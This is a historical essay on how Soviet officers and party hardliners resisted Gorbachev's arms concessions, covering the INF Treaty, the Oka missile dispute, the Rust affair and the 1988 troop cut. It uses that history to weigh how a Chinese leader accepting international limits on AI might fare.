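# Soviet military and hardline resistance to Gorbachev's arms concessions, and what it suggests about a Chinese leader who accepts limits on AI

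## How the Soviet Union decided on arms, and how it could remove a leader

Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union from March 1985 until it dissolved in December 1991. He wound down the arms race with the United States, mostly on terms that required the Soviet side to give up more weapons than its rivals. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops and asked for nothing in return. The CFE Treaty of 1990 capped tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons in Europe, where the Soviet bloc had more of them. Many of his senior officers objected. In August 1991 a group of his ministers and officials, the State Committee (GKChP, from its Russian initials), declared a state of emergency and claimed power.

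The role of the arms concessions in that coup is disputed, since the plotters also feared the break-up of the country and the collapse of its economy. A similar question now arises about China, because an international agreement to limit artificial intelligence would require a Chinese leader to accept constraints that some of his own officers and officials might resent. The Soviet case is a well-documented example of a one-party leader who did something comparable. Understanding it requires knowing who decided on weapons in Moscow, who only advised, and who could dismiss the leader.

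### The bodies that decided

The Communist Party ruled, and the ministries carried out its decisions. The General Secretary headed the party and sat on the Politburo, the small committee of party leaders that made the main decisions. In July 1987 the Politburo had fourteen full members, all civilians, as well as candidate members who could speak but not vote. The Central Committee, a body of several hundred officials that met a few times a year, formally elected both the Politburo and the General Secretary.

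Military policy went through the Defence Council, which Gorbachev chaired as General Secretary of the party. Its membership was secret. The CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), a declassified intelligence assessment, lists the probable members: the General Secretary and his deputy in the party, the premier, the head of state, the ministers of defence and foreign affairs, the head of the KGB (the security service), and the officials in charge of the arms industry. The Chief of the General Staff acted as secretary and may not have been a formal member. He led the senior officers in the Defence Ministry who planned Soviet forces, while the ministry ran the services day to day.

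Arms control needed a further group, because a treaty position concerned diplomats, spies and weapons designers as well as soldiers. According to Savel'yev and Detinov (1995), in *The Big Five*, the Politburo created a commission to supervise the talks in 1969, and an interagency group called "the Five" did its working-level business. Both men took part in the process. Accounts use the labels slightly differently. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, use "the Five" for the group that met under Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defence industry, as this report does from here on. In February 1988 the group's principals sent Gorbachev a memorandum signed by Zaikov and by the head of the KGB, the foreign minister, the defence minister and the party secretary for foreign policy. *The General Staff's Throw-Weight* (2024), a study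 by the American research organisation CNA, treats the two-level arrangement of commission and interagency group as a model of a working interagency process and finds no comparable body for arms control in Russia today.

Normally the ministries argued out a position in the Five, the Politburo approved it, and the negotiators took it abroad, but a leader did not have to follow this process. Vitaly Kataev, a Central Committee official for the defence industry, told interviewers after the Cold War that a handful of party secretaries and the defence minister had settled the deployment of the SS-20, a medium-range missile, among themselves and without expert advice. Gorbachev could also bypass the process to make concessions. Before his summit with Ronald Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he dropped the old Soviet demand to count British and French nuclear forces, and an essay in Boston Review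 reports that he did so without consulting the military.

### Power without a vote

No officer was a full member of the Politburo under Gorbachev. His first defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, was only ever a candidate member, although the two ministers before him had been full members. The officers' influence came from what they knew. Lambeth (1990) writes in *Is Soviet Defense Policy Becoming Civilianized?* that before 1985 the Defence Ministry and the General Staff had almost exclusive control over military doctrine, force requirements and, to a considerable degree, negotiating positions. Secrecy applied even within the government. In an oral history transcript published by the National Security Archive, a former Soviet diplomat recalls that no Russian diplomat, not even a top ambassador, knew the country's military doctrine. In other testimony at the Archive, the speaker judges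 that Georgy Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, knew somewhat more than his colleagues because he sat in the Five, but still not much.

Control of military information gives the General Staff power over arms decisions. A foreign minister who wants to trade away a missile has to know its range, how many exist, what task it performs and what else could do that task. If only the General Staff has this information, he cannot tell a real military need from a bargaining claim, and the leader hears one estimate when he might have heard several. CNA argues more generally that the Russian military's influence on the process depends on how well it can monopolise information and keep civilians out.

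War planning is one example. Savranskaya and Blanton describe studies from 1968 and 1972 in which a General Staff research institute tested the official plan for a war in Europe, which assumed an advance of 150 km a day. The analysts found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not manage even 50 km a day and that most of them would die of radiation. Party doctrine held that socialism would win any war with capitalism, so formal exercises went on assuming victory and the findings stayed with the planners. As late as June 1988, Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister for twenty-eight years, told the Politburo that the high command had built ever more nuclear weapons on the assumption that it would win. Gorbachev's foreign policy aide recorded the remark in *Notes from a Meeting of the Politburo* (Chernyaev, 1988). Gromyko put the whole blame on the political leadership. His account may be too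 simple, since the Boston Review essay holds that the Politburo had privately agreed since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war. The weapons programmes continued whichever account is right.

Because of its expertise, the General Staff also wrote the first drafts of arms proposals. In the spring of 1985 its chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had a few specialists secretly prepare a programme for abolishing all nuclear weapons. The draft was nearly ready by midsummer, but Akhromeyev held it back, even from his own minister, until the end of the year, when Gorbachev had met Reagan and wanted something bold. Savranskaya and Blanton point out that the plan favoured the Soviet Union, since it would have removed the West's nuclear weapons from Europe and left the Soviet advantage in conventional forces intact. Gorbachev announced it in January 1986. But according to his spokesman Andrei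 Grachev, adopting the generals' own proposal let Gorbachev hold them to deep cuts they had never expected to make.

According to two of the CIA's sources, Yuri Andropov, who ruled from 1982 to 1984, decided to give the Defence Council a civilian staff that could assess foreign threats independently of the officers. The plan was never carried out, perhaps because he was dying and perhaps because the military resisted. Gorbachev got further. The Foreign Ministry acquired an arms control department, and Lieutenant General Viktor Starodubov, a General Staff expert on the technical details, moved to the party apparatus, where he could check his former colleagues' figures. Leaders also began to listen to civilian scientists. Even so, Lambeth judged in 1990 that the Defence Ministry and the General Staff still worked out the technical substance of defence policy, and he saw no sign that either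 had let civilians in.

### What the leader could do to officers, and what could be done to him

The General Secretary could check the military by appointing and dismissing its leaders. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff before Akhromeyev, had pressed the leadership hard for more military spending, and in September 1984 it demoted him to a regional command. At Minsk in July 1985, Gorbachev reportedly told commanders that the party ran the army and not the reverse, and that if they did not put their house in order, other officers would. By the spring of 1987 he had replaced more than a third of the top military leadership. That May a young West German landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the scandal to retire Sokolov. The new defense minister, General Dmitry Yazov, had been the most junior of fourteen deputy ministers, had never served in the General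 Staff and owed his rise to Gorbachev.

The party could also discipline officers further down, since senior officers were party members and a reprimand or expulsion could end a career. Several were expelled over the aircraft incident, and officers who tried to reopen a missile concession later that year were threatened with expulsion. The CIA concluded in October 1987 that military discontent was no serious danger to Gorbachev by itself. He was more vulnerable to civilians. Most Politburo members owed him nothing, and several senior ones reportedly thought he was too hopeful that treaties would restrain American weapons. If that is right, unhappy generals mattered mainly because they could supply arguments to people with votes.

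The Politburo and the Central Committee could remove a General Secretary at any time, because he had no fixed term. Usually a Politburo majority turned against him and the Central Committee confirmed the result, but the committee could also refuse. In June 1957 a majority of the Politburo voted to depose Nikita Khrushchev, party leader since 1953. He insisted that only the Central Committee could do it, the army flew members to Moscow, and the committee removed his opponents instead. Gorbachev later changed the rules, and from March 1990 a party vote was no longer enough to remove him from power, because he also held a new state presidency. Only the Congress of People's Deputies, the new parliament, could take that office from him, by a two-thirds vote and on the ground that he had broken the constitution.

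### Why a painful concession is believable, and why it may not last

A leader who plans an attack can talk of peace as easily as one who does not. Scholars of international relations therefore look for costly signals, which are acts that show peaceful intent because a leader with hostile plans would lose too much by taking them. Let C be what a leader loses by the act, P what a peaceful leader gains from being believed, and H what a hostile leader gains from being believed. The act separates the two when P is greater than C and C is greater than H. A hostile leader may well gain a good deal if a rival relaxes, so the loss has to be large or has to fall on something that he in particular needs, such as the weapons for the attack or the loyalty of the generals who would lead it.

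A signal seldom separates peaceful leaders from hostile ones completely, but it can still shift a rival's estimate. Suppose the rival thinks a leader is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile, and that a peaceful leader would make a certain concession 60 per cent of the time and a hostile one 10 per cent of the time. If the leader makes the concession, the probability that the leader is peaceful rises from 50 per cent to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86 per cent. If both kinds of leader were equally likely to make it, the probability would stay at 50 per cent.

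Proposing the abolition of nuclear weapons in January 1986 required little sacrifice from the Soviet Union. The plan's drafters thought American acceptance very unlikely, and some of Reagan's officials wanted to dismiss it as a publicity stunt. Gorbachev's unilateral halt to nuclear tests, begun in August 1985, was a greater sacrifice because Soviet weapons programmes lost the tests whatever the Americans did.

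Opposition at home can make a leader's concession more credible, because it shows what he risks by making it, provided the rival sees that opposition. In a closed state the rival often sees little, and a leader may exaggerate the opposition to get better terms. Opposition can also make the concession less likely to last. If a concession gives the leader a chance r of losing office, and his successor would reverse it with probability q, then it survives with probability 1 − rq. With r at 0.4 and q at 0.5, that is 80 per cent. So the concession that best shows what a leader wants may also shorten his time in power. This matters less when the concession is hard to reverse. A successor can recruit soldiers again within a year or two, but to restore a scrapped class of missiles he would have to rebuild both the missiles and the factories that made them.

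### Five forms of cost

Removal from office is the most visible and the rarest way a leader can suffer for making concessions. There are four other ways, and each leaves a different kind of evidence.

| Cost to the leader | How to observe it |
|---|---|
| Removal from office | A dated vote, resignation or seizure of power; the charges and the timing help to show the motive |
| An open challenge | A named person attacks the decision in a meeting, in parliament or in print |
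| Loss of allies | People who once backed the leader resign, change their vote or join his rivals |
| Loss of control over execution | What officials actually destroy, withdraw or declare falls short of the order |
| Compensation paid to objectors | Budgets, promotions or favourable decisions go to the objectors soon after the dispute |

The last is the easiest to miss because it looks like ordinary government. Konstantin Chernenko, Gorbachev's predecessor, wanted to spend on consumer goods, and most officers disliked him for it. Within weeks of his election in 1984, the Politburo excused the army from lending trucks and men for the harvest. The CIA thought the officers probably saw this as a major concession, though it cost the economy little. By August 1985, with Gorbachev in office, *Pravda* was again calling for the army's help with the harvest. Silence is also hard to interpret, because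 officers who say nothing may agree with a concession or may fear being removed, as Sokolov was.

### Khrushchev's cuts and his fall

When Gorbachev began to cut the armed forces, Soviet officers remembered that Khrushchev had made far larger cuts and that his colleagues had later removed him from power. In January 1960, Khrushchev told the Supreme Soviet, the nominal legislature, that the forces had shrunk from 5.76 million men in 1955 to 3.62 million. He proposed to discharge another 1.2 million, a third of those who remained. He argued that nuclear missiles had made mass armies and much of the surface fleet and bomber force obsolete, and that the economy needed the men and the money. The cuts were unilateral, but he saw them as exchanging one kind of military power for another.

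The officers had both personal and professional grievances. The 1960 plan alone was to retire about 250,000 of them, many without a full pension, a civilian trade or a flat. Many commanders also did not believe that missiles could replace large armies, and they resented a politician who rewrote doctrine for them. Khrushchev had also dismissed Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the country's most famous soldier, in October 1957, only months after Zhukov had helped to save him. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev suspended the remaining reductions and raised the published defence budget by about a third. In the table's terms, he retreated and made a large payment to the people who had objected, though American rearmament gave him separate reasons to do both.

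Khrushchev's colleagues removed him more than three years later, in October 1964. They telephoned him at his holiday house on the Black Sea and summoned him to Moscow. On the 13th and 14th the members of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, denounced him in turn until he agreed to go. The Central Committee met on the 14th, heard a report by Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, and approved the change without debate. Leonid Brezhnev took over the party. The public announcement cited age and poor health. Behind closed doors, Khrushchev's colleagues charged that he ruled alone and insulted them, that his farm policies had failed, and that he never stopped reorganising the party and the economy. Some speakers added his gambles over Berlin and Cuba, but the troop cuts were not prominent among the charges.

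The cuts therefore look like a minor cause of Khrushchev's removal. Party officials organised it with the KGB's backing, and his reorganisations threatened their own posts. According to the CIA's short history of the period, his relations with the military were tense in his last years, and it did nothing to block his fall. That passivity mattered less than the army's rescue of him in 1957 might suggest. In 1957 the Central Committee was on his side, and military aircraft only had to bring its members together. By 1964 he had lost the committee too, and only force would have kept him in office. The cuts also don't fully explain the army's coldness, because Zhukov's dismissal was an equally good reason for it.

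Khrushchev's cuts did not last. Brezhnev and his colleagues had concluded that the ventures in Berlin and Cuba failed for lack of military power, and from the mid-1960s they paid for a sustained build-up of every major branch of the forces. Officers invoked Khrushchev against Gorbachev's missile concession in 1987 and again in 1988. *The Soviet Turn Toward Conventional Force Reduction* (Gelman 1989) records that in 1988 a deputy defence minister publicly called the earlier cuts a terrible blow to the country's defences.

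### The quality of the evidence

The archives of the Soviet General Staff remain closed. Savranskaya and Blanton call this a major gap, which the opened files of former Warsaw Pact members only partly fill. Evidence of what officers thought of a concession at the time therefore has to come mostly from interviews, memoirs and what they dared to print.

The memoirists were defending themselves. Akhromeyev, who wrote his memoir with Kornienko, wanted to show that he had not agreed to the concessions his fellow officers held against him, while Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, wanted to show that the military had agreed. Their accounts contradict each other about who was in the room at one meeting in April 1987, and only the transcripts settle it. Much of the detail about the Politburo comes from notes by Gorbachev's aides, among them Anatoly Chernyaev, who believed in the policy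 and chose what to write down.

American intelligence reports from the time are useful because they were written before anyone knew the outcome, but they drew on incomplete evidence. The CIA's analysts said they relied largely on secondary sources, and they knew that some of the Soviet officials who talked about coming defence cuts meant Washington to hear it. In October 1987 the analysts were confident that the army posed no threat to Gorbachev, but this was before the troop cut, the CFE Treaty and the loss of Eastern Europe.

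## The INF Treaty and the Oka missile, 1987

The INF Treaty was the first agreement in which Gorbachev accepted much deeper cuts than the United States did. Most of his senior officers tolerated the treaty as a whole, and some defended it, but they objected to destroying the Oka missile, which NATO called the SS-23. The army had received the Oka only recently. It had tested the missile to a range of 400 km, so the Oka seemed to fall outside the treaty's ban, which started at 500 km.

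### The officers' own plan

The General Staff had itself proposed giving up medium-range missiles in its January 1986 programme to abolish nuclear weapons. In the first stage, lasting five to eight years, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their strategic weapons, those with the range to reach each other's territory, and remove every medium-range missile from Europe. In the second, starting in 1990, Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all the nuclear powers would stop testing and scrap their tactical weapons, the short-range ones for use in battle. In the third, starting in 1995, they would destroy their remaining nuclear weapons.

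Akhromeyev stood to gain from either American answer. If Washington refused, Moscow would have a propaganda point and a strong position in the talks, and if it accepted, Moscow would be left with the larger conventional forces. Grachev compared this to Reagan's 1981 "zero option", a proposal that both sides do without medium-range missiles, which its American drafters had also expected the other side to reject.

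Grachev's claim that Gorbachev used the plan to trap his generals is only partly convincing. Grachev was also Gorbachev's biographer, and he may be crediting Gorbachev in hindsight with more cunning than he had. The plan did make it awkward for Akhromeyev to oppose removing medium-range missiles from Europe, and he accepted their removal at Reykjavik. But as Savranskaya and Blanton explain, the Defence Ministry agreed there only on condition that the removal was part of a package with cuts in strategic weapons and limits on American missile defence. The 1986 plan would also have abolished the Oka, but only in its second stage, when every other nuclear power would give up its tactical weapons too. The plan committed the generals to a goal but left most of the terms open, and they fought over those terms in 1987.

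### Untying the package

The package was an obstacle because Reagan would not limit the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his programme to build missile defences, some of them in space. As long as Gorbachev insisted on the package, he could not have a treaty on medium-range missiles without a settlement on SDI. Akhromeyev still defended the package in early February 1987, when he told a delegation from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, that Moscow would move forward only on that basis. The delegation, which included Henry Kissinger, answered that the two sides would make no progress unless they negotiated the issues separately.

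On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, a party secretary close to Gorbachev, drew on the same visit to argue for separation. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which published a summary of his memorandum, he argued mainly from American politics and said little about Soviet security beyond implying that the concessions would not harm it. The Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, and the right wing was strong in his administration. Yakovlev argued that Gorbachev had to offer something large soon if he wanted any agreement before Reagan left office in January 1989. The Soviet Union was also due to end its halt to nuclear tests with an explosion the next day, and a bold offer would soften the effect on European opinion.

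Gorbachev had also become less afraid of SDI. Soviet physicists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev doubted that it could work, which gave him less reason to hold up a treaty over it.

The Politburo approved the separation on 26 February. Gromyko, by then head of state, formally proposed it, although the Archive's editors think the inner circle had probably settled the matter beforehand. Everyone present spoke in favour, including Sokolov and Yegor Ligachev, the second man in the party, who both later criticised the treaty. Gorbachev announced the decision two days later. Savranskaya and Blanton, citing an interview with General Anatoly Gribkov, report that the military thought Gorbachev was giving in to Reagan but that at first nobody wanted to oppose him openly. Sokolov's support at the meeting is therefore weak evidence that he agreed with the decision.

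This was a unilateral concession, since Gorbachev gave up a means of pressure on SDI and received no promise in return. That pressure may have been weak. In an oral history from ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, a former official recalls being confident that Moscow would eventually have to back down, because tying these missiles to SDI and strategic arms would do it too much political damage.

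### How the Oka came into the treaty

The negotiators next had to decide what to do about shorter-range missiles, which the treaty eventually defined as those that fly 500 to 1,000 km. It defined intermediate-range missiles as those that fly 1,000 to 5,500 km. The Soviet Union had hundreds of shorter-range missiles, mostly SS-12s, and the United States had none in service. On 10 April 1987 Gorbachev offered to freeze the number of these missiles and then reduce it.

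On 13 April Shevardnadze agreed in principle with George Shultz, the American secretary of state, that the treaty should cover shorter-range missiles. Gorbachev confirmed this the next day. Shultz pressed him to include the Oka and demanded equality, meaning an American right to build as many shorter-range missiles as the Soviet Union kept. If the treaty left out the Oka, Shultz said, the United States would have to put similar missiles in Europe. Gorbachev offered to destroy all the Soviet shorter-range missiles, which would leave the United States none to match. He complained repeatedly that the Americans were wringing concessions out of him, and Shultz replied, "I'm weeping for you."

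Akhromeyev normally attended such talks, but only Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Anatoly Dobrynin, a party secretary and former ambassador to Washington, represented the Soviet side during the discussion of shorter-range missiles. The CIA counted Shevardnadze's and Dobrynin's appointments among the steps Gorbachev had taken to tighten his control over security policy. Akhromeyev joined after a break, when the discussion turned to strategic weapons, and nobody told him what Gorbachev had just conceded. The next day's press gave the impression that he had attended the whole meeting and so must have agreed to the concession. Akhromeyev and Kornienko later wrote that Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had deliberately excluded him. The transcripts confirm his absence but cannot prove the motive. The charge is plausible, though, because he and Sokolov had already put their strong opposition on record.

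Shultz and Shevardnadze met again that evening. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* lists an American general among the participants but no Soviet officer. Shultz reviewed what he thought the two sides had agreed: the treaty would restrain the SS-12 and the SS-23 worldwide, Gorbachev wanted the number to be zero, and Washington owed him an answer. Shevardnadze said the two sides were closer but some points needed study. His deputy, Alexander Bessmertnykh, added that not everything Shultz had mentioned was agreed. Shultz joked that the experts would speak up if their ministers misspoke, and Shevardnadze said he doubted they would be so brave.

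The concession was thus not yet final, and NATO's ministers did not endorse eliminating both groups of missiles until 12 June. Meanwhile, Gorbachev kept it from the Politburo. On 16 April he told his colleagues that the conversation with Shultz had been "good but empty", and the Archive's summary of the session does not mention a concession on shorter-range missiles. He announced it to them on 9 July, twelve weeks after making it. In his defence, he had no American answer to report until June. But Sokolov, who was still a candidate member in April and could have objected at the session, had lost his post by July.

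Gorbachev presented the decision in July as a blow to the Pershing missiles in West Germany. West Germany owned 72 old Pershing IAs, and the Americans held their warheads. In June the Pentagon had proposed shortening the range of its newer Pershing IIs and giving them to the West Germans instead of destroying them. A ban on shorter-range missiles would prevent this, which was a real gain for Moscow. Savranskaya and Blanton write that Chancellor Helmut Kohl had agreed by 9 July to scrap the Pershing IAs, but the Archive's documents date his offer to 26 August. Gorbachev therefore could not, in July, count it as something he had gained in exchange for the Oka.

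### The case for keeping the missile

Officers had a serious argument for keeping the Oka. Its tested range was below the treaty's lower limit, and the Americans were giving up nothing comparable. They remained free to replace their Lance battlefield missile with a successor that would fly about 450 km. The Oka was modern and highly mobile, the army was proud of it, and Soviet diplomats might have traded it for something later. *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (Chekov 2024) also cites a 1985 American intelligence assessment that the short-range missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia made it easier for Soviet forces to strike NATO's Pershing IIs and cruise missiles first. However, missiles like the Oka would no longer be needed for that task once the treaty had removed the targets.

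The argument from range was weaker than it looked. On 16 October 1987, a week before Shultz met Gorbachev again, Akhromeyev presented the Five with the question of whether to give the Americans the facts about the Oka. According to the reference papers in Kataev's collection at the Hoover Institution, cited by Savranskaya and Blanton, the missile could reach up to 600 km with a modification called the Oka-U. The drafters advised against telling the Americans and wanted the Soviet side to insist that its range was 400 km. Since Gorbachev had already given the missile away, they also suggested lowering the treaty's minimum range from 500 to 400 km, so that the ban would cover the successor to the Lance.

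Shultz therefore had better grounds for his demand than the official Soviet figure implied. A treaty that did not cover the Oka would have left the Soviet army with a missile whose range it could extend past the limit. Only the designers and a small circle of senior officers knew this well, according to Savranskaya and Blanton, and it is unclear whether Gorbachev or Shevardnadze knew it in April. If they did not, the General Staff had let them negotiate using a technical figure that was also a bargaining position.

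Even so, the papers do not refute every complaint. The army had never tested the missile beyond 400 km, and the Americans could presumably have extended the new Lance's range as well. The Oka's range also does not excuse Gorbachev for excluding his chief military adviser. The proposal to lower the limit was a belated attempt to get something in return for the Oka, but the final treaty kept the limit at 500 km.

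Some Russian participants, Kataev and Detinov among them, believed that Moscow had in effect traded the Oka for an end to the Lance programme. The Americans did not recognise any such bargain. In May 1989 Gorbachev complained to James Baker, Shultz's successor, that Washington was still planning the new missile. Baker's aide Rozanne Ridgway, who had taken part in the talks of April 1987, replied that the treaty covered the Oka because its range exceeded 500 km and that the two sides had not been discussing the Lance. NATO postponed the missile that month, and Washington cancelled it in 1990. Chekov attributes the postponement to the Soviet troop cuts of December 1988 and the cancellation to the upheaval in Eastern Europe, and he thinks these changes could have stopped the missile even if the Soviet army had kept the Oka.

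The sacrifice also failed to impress some of the people a costly signal should have persuaded. On 24 November 1987 Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, predicted that Gorbachev would agree only to arms reductions that protected Soviet advantages. By then Gorbachev had accepted a treaty that required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

### Sokolov's protest and the Rust affair

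According to Grachev, Sokolov called the Oka decision a "state crime" in the Central Committee building and compared it to Khrushchev's destruction of the navy and the air force. For a defence minister, this was an open challenge, though he made it to party officials, not the public.

On 28 May 1987 Mathias Rust, a nineteen-year-old West German, flew a single-engined Cessna from Finland across hundreds of miles of Soviet territory and landed beside Red Square. Soviet radar and interceptors had tracked him, as RFE/RL notes, but the air force did nothing to stop him. The Politburo held a special meeting on 30 May. That evening, according to Stars and Stripes (1987), Soviet news media announced the retirement of the defence minister, Sokolov, who was 75, and the dismissal of Alexander Koldunov, the head of the air defences. Yazov replaced Sokolov.

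More officers lost their careers in June. The military newspaper *Red Star* disclosed that Marshal Anatoly Konstantinov, who commanded Moscow's air defences, had lost his post for behaving like a dictator and putting himself above the party. The party also expelled two air force generals, an army general, a colonel and an unknown number of others, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Moscow Air Defense Leadership Purged*. Boris Yeltsin, then Moscow party chief and an ally of Gorbachev, complained that some commanders had grown "too cocky". Gorbachev took the unusual step of criticising the army's lack of discipline before the Central Committee.

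Savranskaya and Blanton argue that the landing gave Gorbachev an opening to remove senior officers who opposed the treaty. The timing fits, since Sokolov lost his post less than seven weeks after the Oka decision. But Western diplomats had speculated for months that Gorbachev wanted a younger minister, as Time's *Welcome to Moscow* reported that week. Many of the other men the party punished were responsible for air defences that had failed publicly. Akhromeyev kept his job, though he had opposed the Oka decision as firmly as Sokolov had. The quarrel over the missile was probably an additional reason to dismiss a minister Gorbachev already wanted to replace.

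Whatever the motive, anyone who hoped to reopen the decision had now seen how easily the party could dismiss marshals. The generals also had no senior officer willing to lead a fight. The Spectator (1987) wrote in June that they had lacked a forceful spokesman since Ogarkov's removal in 1984.

Some officers still tried to change the decision. Akhromeyev wrote in his memoir that the leadership blocked every attempt to reopen the Oka question before the signing, and threatened party discipline against officers from the negotiating teams who criticised the decision at party meetings. He wrote that the military gave way about a week before the Washington summit in December, and that the government formally decided to include the missile only then. Kornienko told Savranskaya that this had taken six months of pressure and that some people never signed. Gorbachev had promised the Americans that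 he would include the Oka more than seven months before he had the military's written consent.

Gorbachev and Reagan signed the treaty on 8 December. On 29 December, members of the party organisation in the General Staff's Legal and Treaty Department met and voiced their anger about the concessions and how the leadership had made them. General Nikolai Chervov, who headed the department, had worked with Akhromeyev on the 1986 abolition plan. If that plan had trapped anyone, it should have been these officers, yet they still objected to the terms. Akhromeyev discussed their complaints with them. In February 1988, Zaikov and four colleagues sent Gorbachev a memorandum that was positive overall, but they acknowledged that the ministries had communicated badly and that the Soviet side had made significant concessions.

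### What the two sides destroyed

The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the end of the elimination period three years later, according to Brookings (2016).

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range (1,000–5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range (500–1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

Of the missiles the Soviet Union destroyed, 239 were Okas, or about 13 per cent. Without them it would still have destroyed 1,607, nearly twice the American number, so the officers were contesting a small part of the imbalance. They found the rest easier to accept because most of the Soviet missiles were in reserve. Chekov counts 667 deployed Soviet missiles and 442 American ones, a much narrower gap than the one between the totals.

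Akhromeyev defended the treaty publicly in early 1988, before a Soviet legislative panel considering ratification. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Pact to Free Troops, Save $80 Million, Soviet Military Says*, he told the panel that some of the Soviet missiles were old, and that counting only modern medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union would lose 650 and the United States 689. The treaty would also release tens of thousands of soldiers from their present duties, and another general put the savings at more than $80 million. Akhromeyev added that the American missiles could reach Moscow in ten minutes or less, while the banned Soviet missiles could not reach the United States at all. He worried mainly that NATO would make up for its losses with other weapons, a concern he had already raised in *Pravda*, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Warn NATO Not to Boost Nuclear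 Forces*.

Savranskaya and Blanton think the military supported the treaty mainly because of the American missiles' short flight time. Gorbachev told colleagues in October 1986 that the Pershing II was a gun to the country's temple, and Dmitry Ustinov, defence minister until 1984, had thought it was meant to kill the leadership in a first strike. Both men overrated it. Chekov shows that its range was 1,800 km, not the 2,500 km Soviet officers assumed, so it could not reach Moscow from its bases in southern West Germany, and that nine of its eighteen test launches had technical problems. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021) note in *The INF Treaty of 1987* that the Soviets estimated its flight time at five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts calculated fifteen to twenty. But the officers judged the treaty by the threat they believed in. Years of alarm about the Pershing II, much of it from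 the military itself, made it easier for Gorbachev to defend an unequal exchange.

The hearing is weak evidence of what officers thought in private. The Politburo had already approved the treaty, so ratification was certain, and nobody on the panel asked a critical question. Kornienko, who chaired it, said that few people were against the treaty but admitted that "not a few" had concerns. The memoirs of Akhromeyev and Chervov are better evidence. According to Chekov, both men wrote when they no longer had to defend official policy, and they supported the treaty in general but condemned the loss of the Oka.

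### The missiles that turned up in Eastern Europe

In October 1989 the Soviet Union declared that it had finished destroying its SS-23s. The following March, East Germany announced that it was scrapping some of its own. *The SS-23 Issue* (Hyde, 1990), a protest by an American congressman, recounts that Moscow then admitted under questioning that it had also supplied Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. East Germany had 24 of the missiles, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) calculated that if all the missiles reported in Czechoslovakia were also SS-23s, East Germany and Czechoslovakia together held 96, or about 30 per cent of known Soviet production.

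Moscow replied that it had handed the missiles over before the treaty applied and that the new owners had never signed it. American officials accused Moscow of bad faith. One of them told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that the Soviets would look "even conniving", because they had objected so strongly to West Germany's Pershings during the talks.

The transfers would count as evasion by the military only if officers made them without Gorbachev's approval to save missiles from destruction. The dates are too vague to show this. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) reports that Moscow claimed the transfers came before the signing in December 1987. According to other reports, Moscow claimed only that they came before the treaty took effect in June 1988. Transfers before April 1987 would have been ordinary deliveries to allies, because Gorbachev had not yet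 given up the missile, but transfers that autumn would look far more suspicious. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1990) called the Soviet claim impossible to prove, although the American government had evidently accepted it.

Gorbachev told Baker in May 1989 that, "as it turns out", his side had not got rid of all its Okas. He may have just learned of the transfers, or he may only have meant that the work was unfinished, which was true at the time. The Soviet government concealed the missiles from the Americans, but no known evidence links that concealment to the officers who had fought for the Oka. Germany and the Eastern European states destroyed their Okas between 1991 and 2002 (Richter 2021, *Implementing the INF-Treaty*).

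### What the treaty cost Gorbachev

The treaty did Gorbachev little political harm in 1987. No one tried to remove him, and in late June, ten weeks after the Oka decision, the Central Committee strengthened his position. Yakovlev, who had argued for untying the package, became a full member of the Politburo, and Yazov became a candidate member, as Sokolov had been, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Politburo Shake-up, Policy Moves Bolster Gorbachev*. Sokolov was the only senior figure to mount an open challenge, and he was out of office by the end of May. Later objectors spoke at closed party meetings or worked through the Five.

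The loss of allies is harder to measure. Akhromeyev kept working for the policy, and at the Washington summit he even offered to let inspectors count the bombs on each bomber, an offer that his American counterpart, Paul Nitze, refused. But he dated the "first serious crack" between the Defence Ministry and Shevardnadze to the Oka decision, and he left the General Staff a year after the summit. Officers and conservative deputies attacked Shevardnadze over the missile until the end of 1990.

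Gorbachev kept control over how the treaty was carried out. His army destroyed 1,846 missiles on schedule, under inspections more intrusive than any it had accepted before, and the missiles in Eastern Europe were the only serious exception. There is no clear sign that he compensated the objectors. Khrushchev had tried to satisfy his officers in 1961 with a larger budget, whereas Gorbachev relied on secrecy, dismissals and party discipline. These methods did him little harm at the time, but they left the officers convinced that he had given up a good missile without their knowledge. Chekov finds that critics, especially in the military and the arms industry, continued to attack the treaty over the Oka long after the Soviet Union collapsed.

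## The cut of 500,000 troops and Marshal Akhromeyev's resignation, 1988

The INF Treaty of December 1987 did not limit the Soviet Union's conventional forces, the largest expense in its military budget. On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that he would cut those forces by 500,000 men within two years and ask for nothing in return. His senior officers had argued for more than a year that such a cut should come only through negotiation. They lost that argument, but they wrote the plans for carrying out the cut, which gave them a second chance to shape it.

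### Parity and sufficiency

Soviet planners had long sized their forces for parity, which meant matching the combined strength of NATO. Gorbachev at first agreed. In April 1985 he told a closed meeting of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, that parity was vital to its members' security, according to *The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance*, a history based on archives from the former bloc. Two years later he told the Politburo that even parity no longer guaranteed anything.

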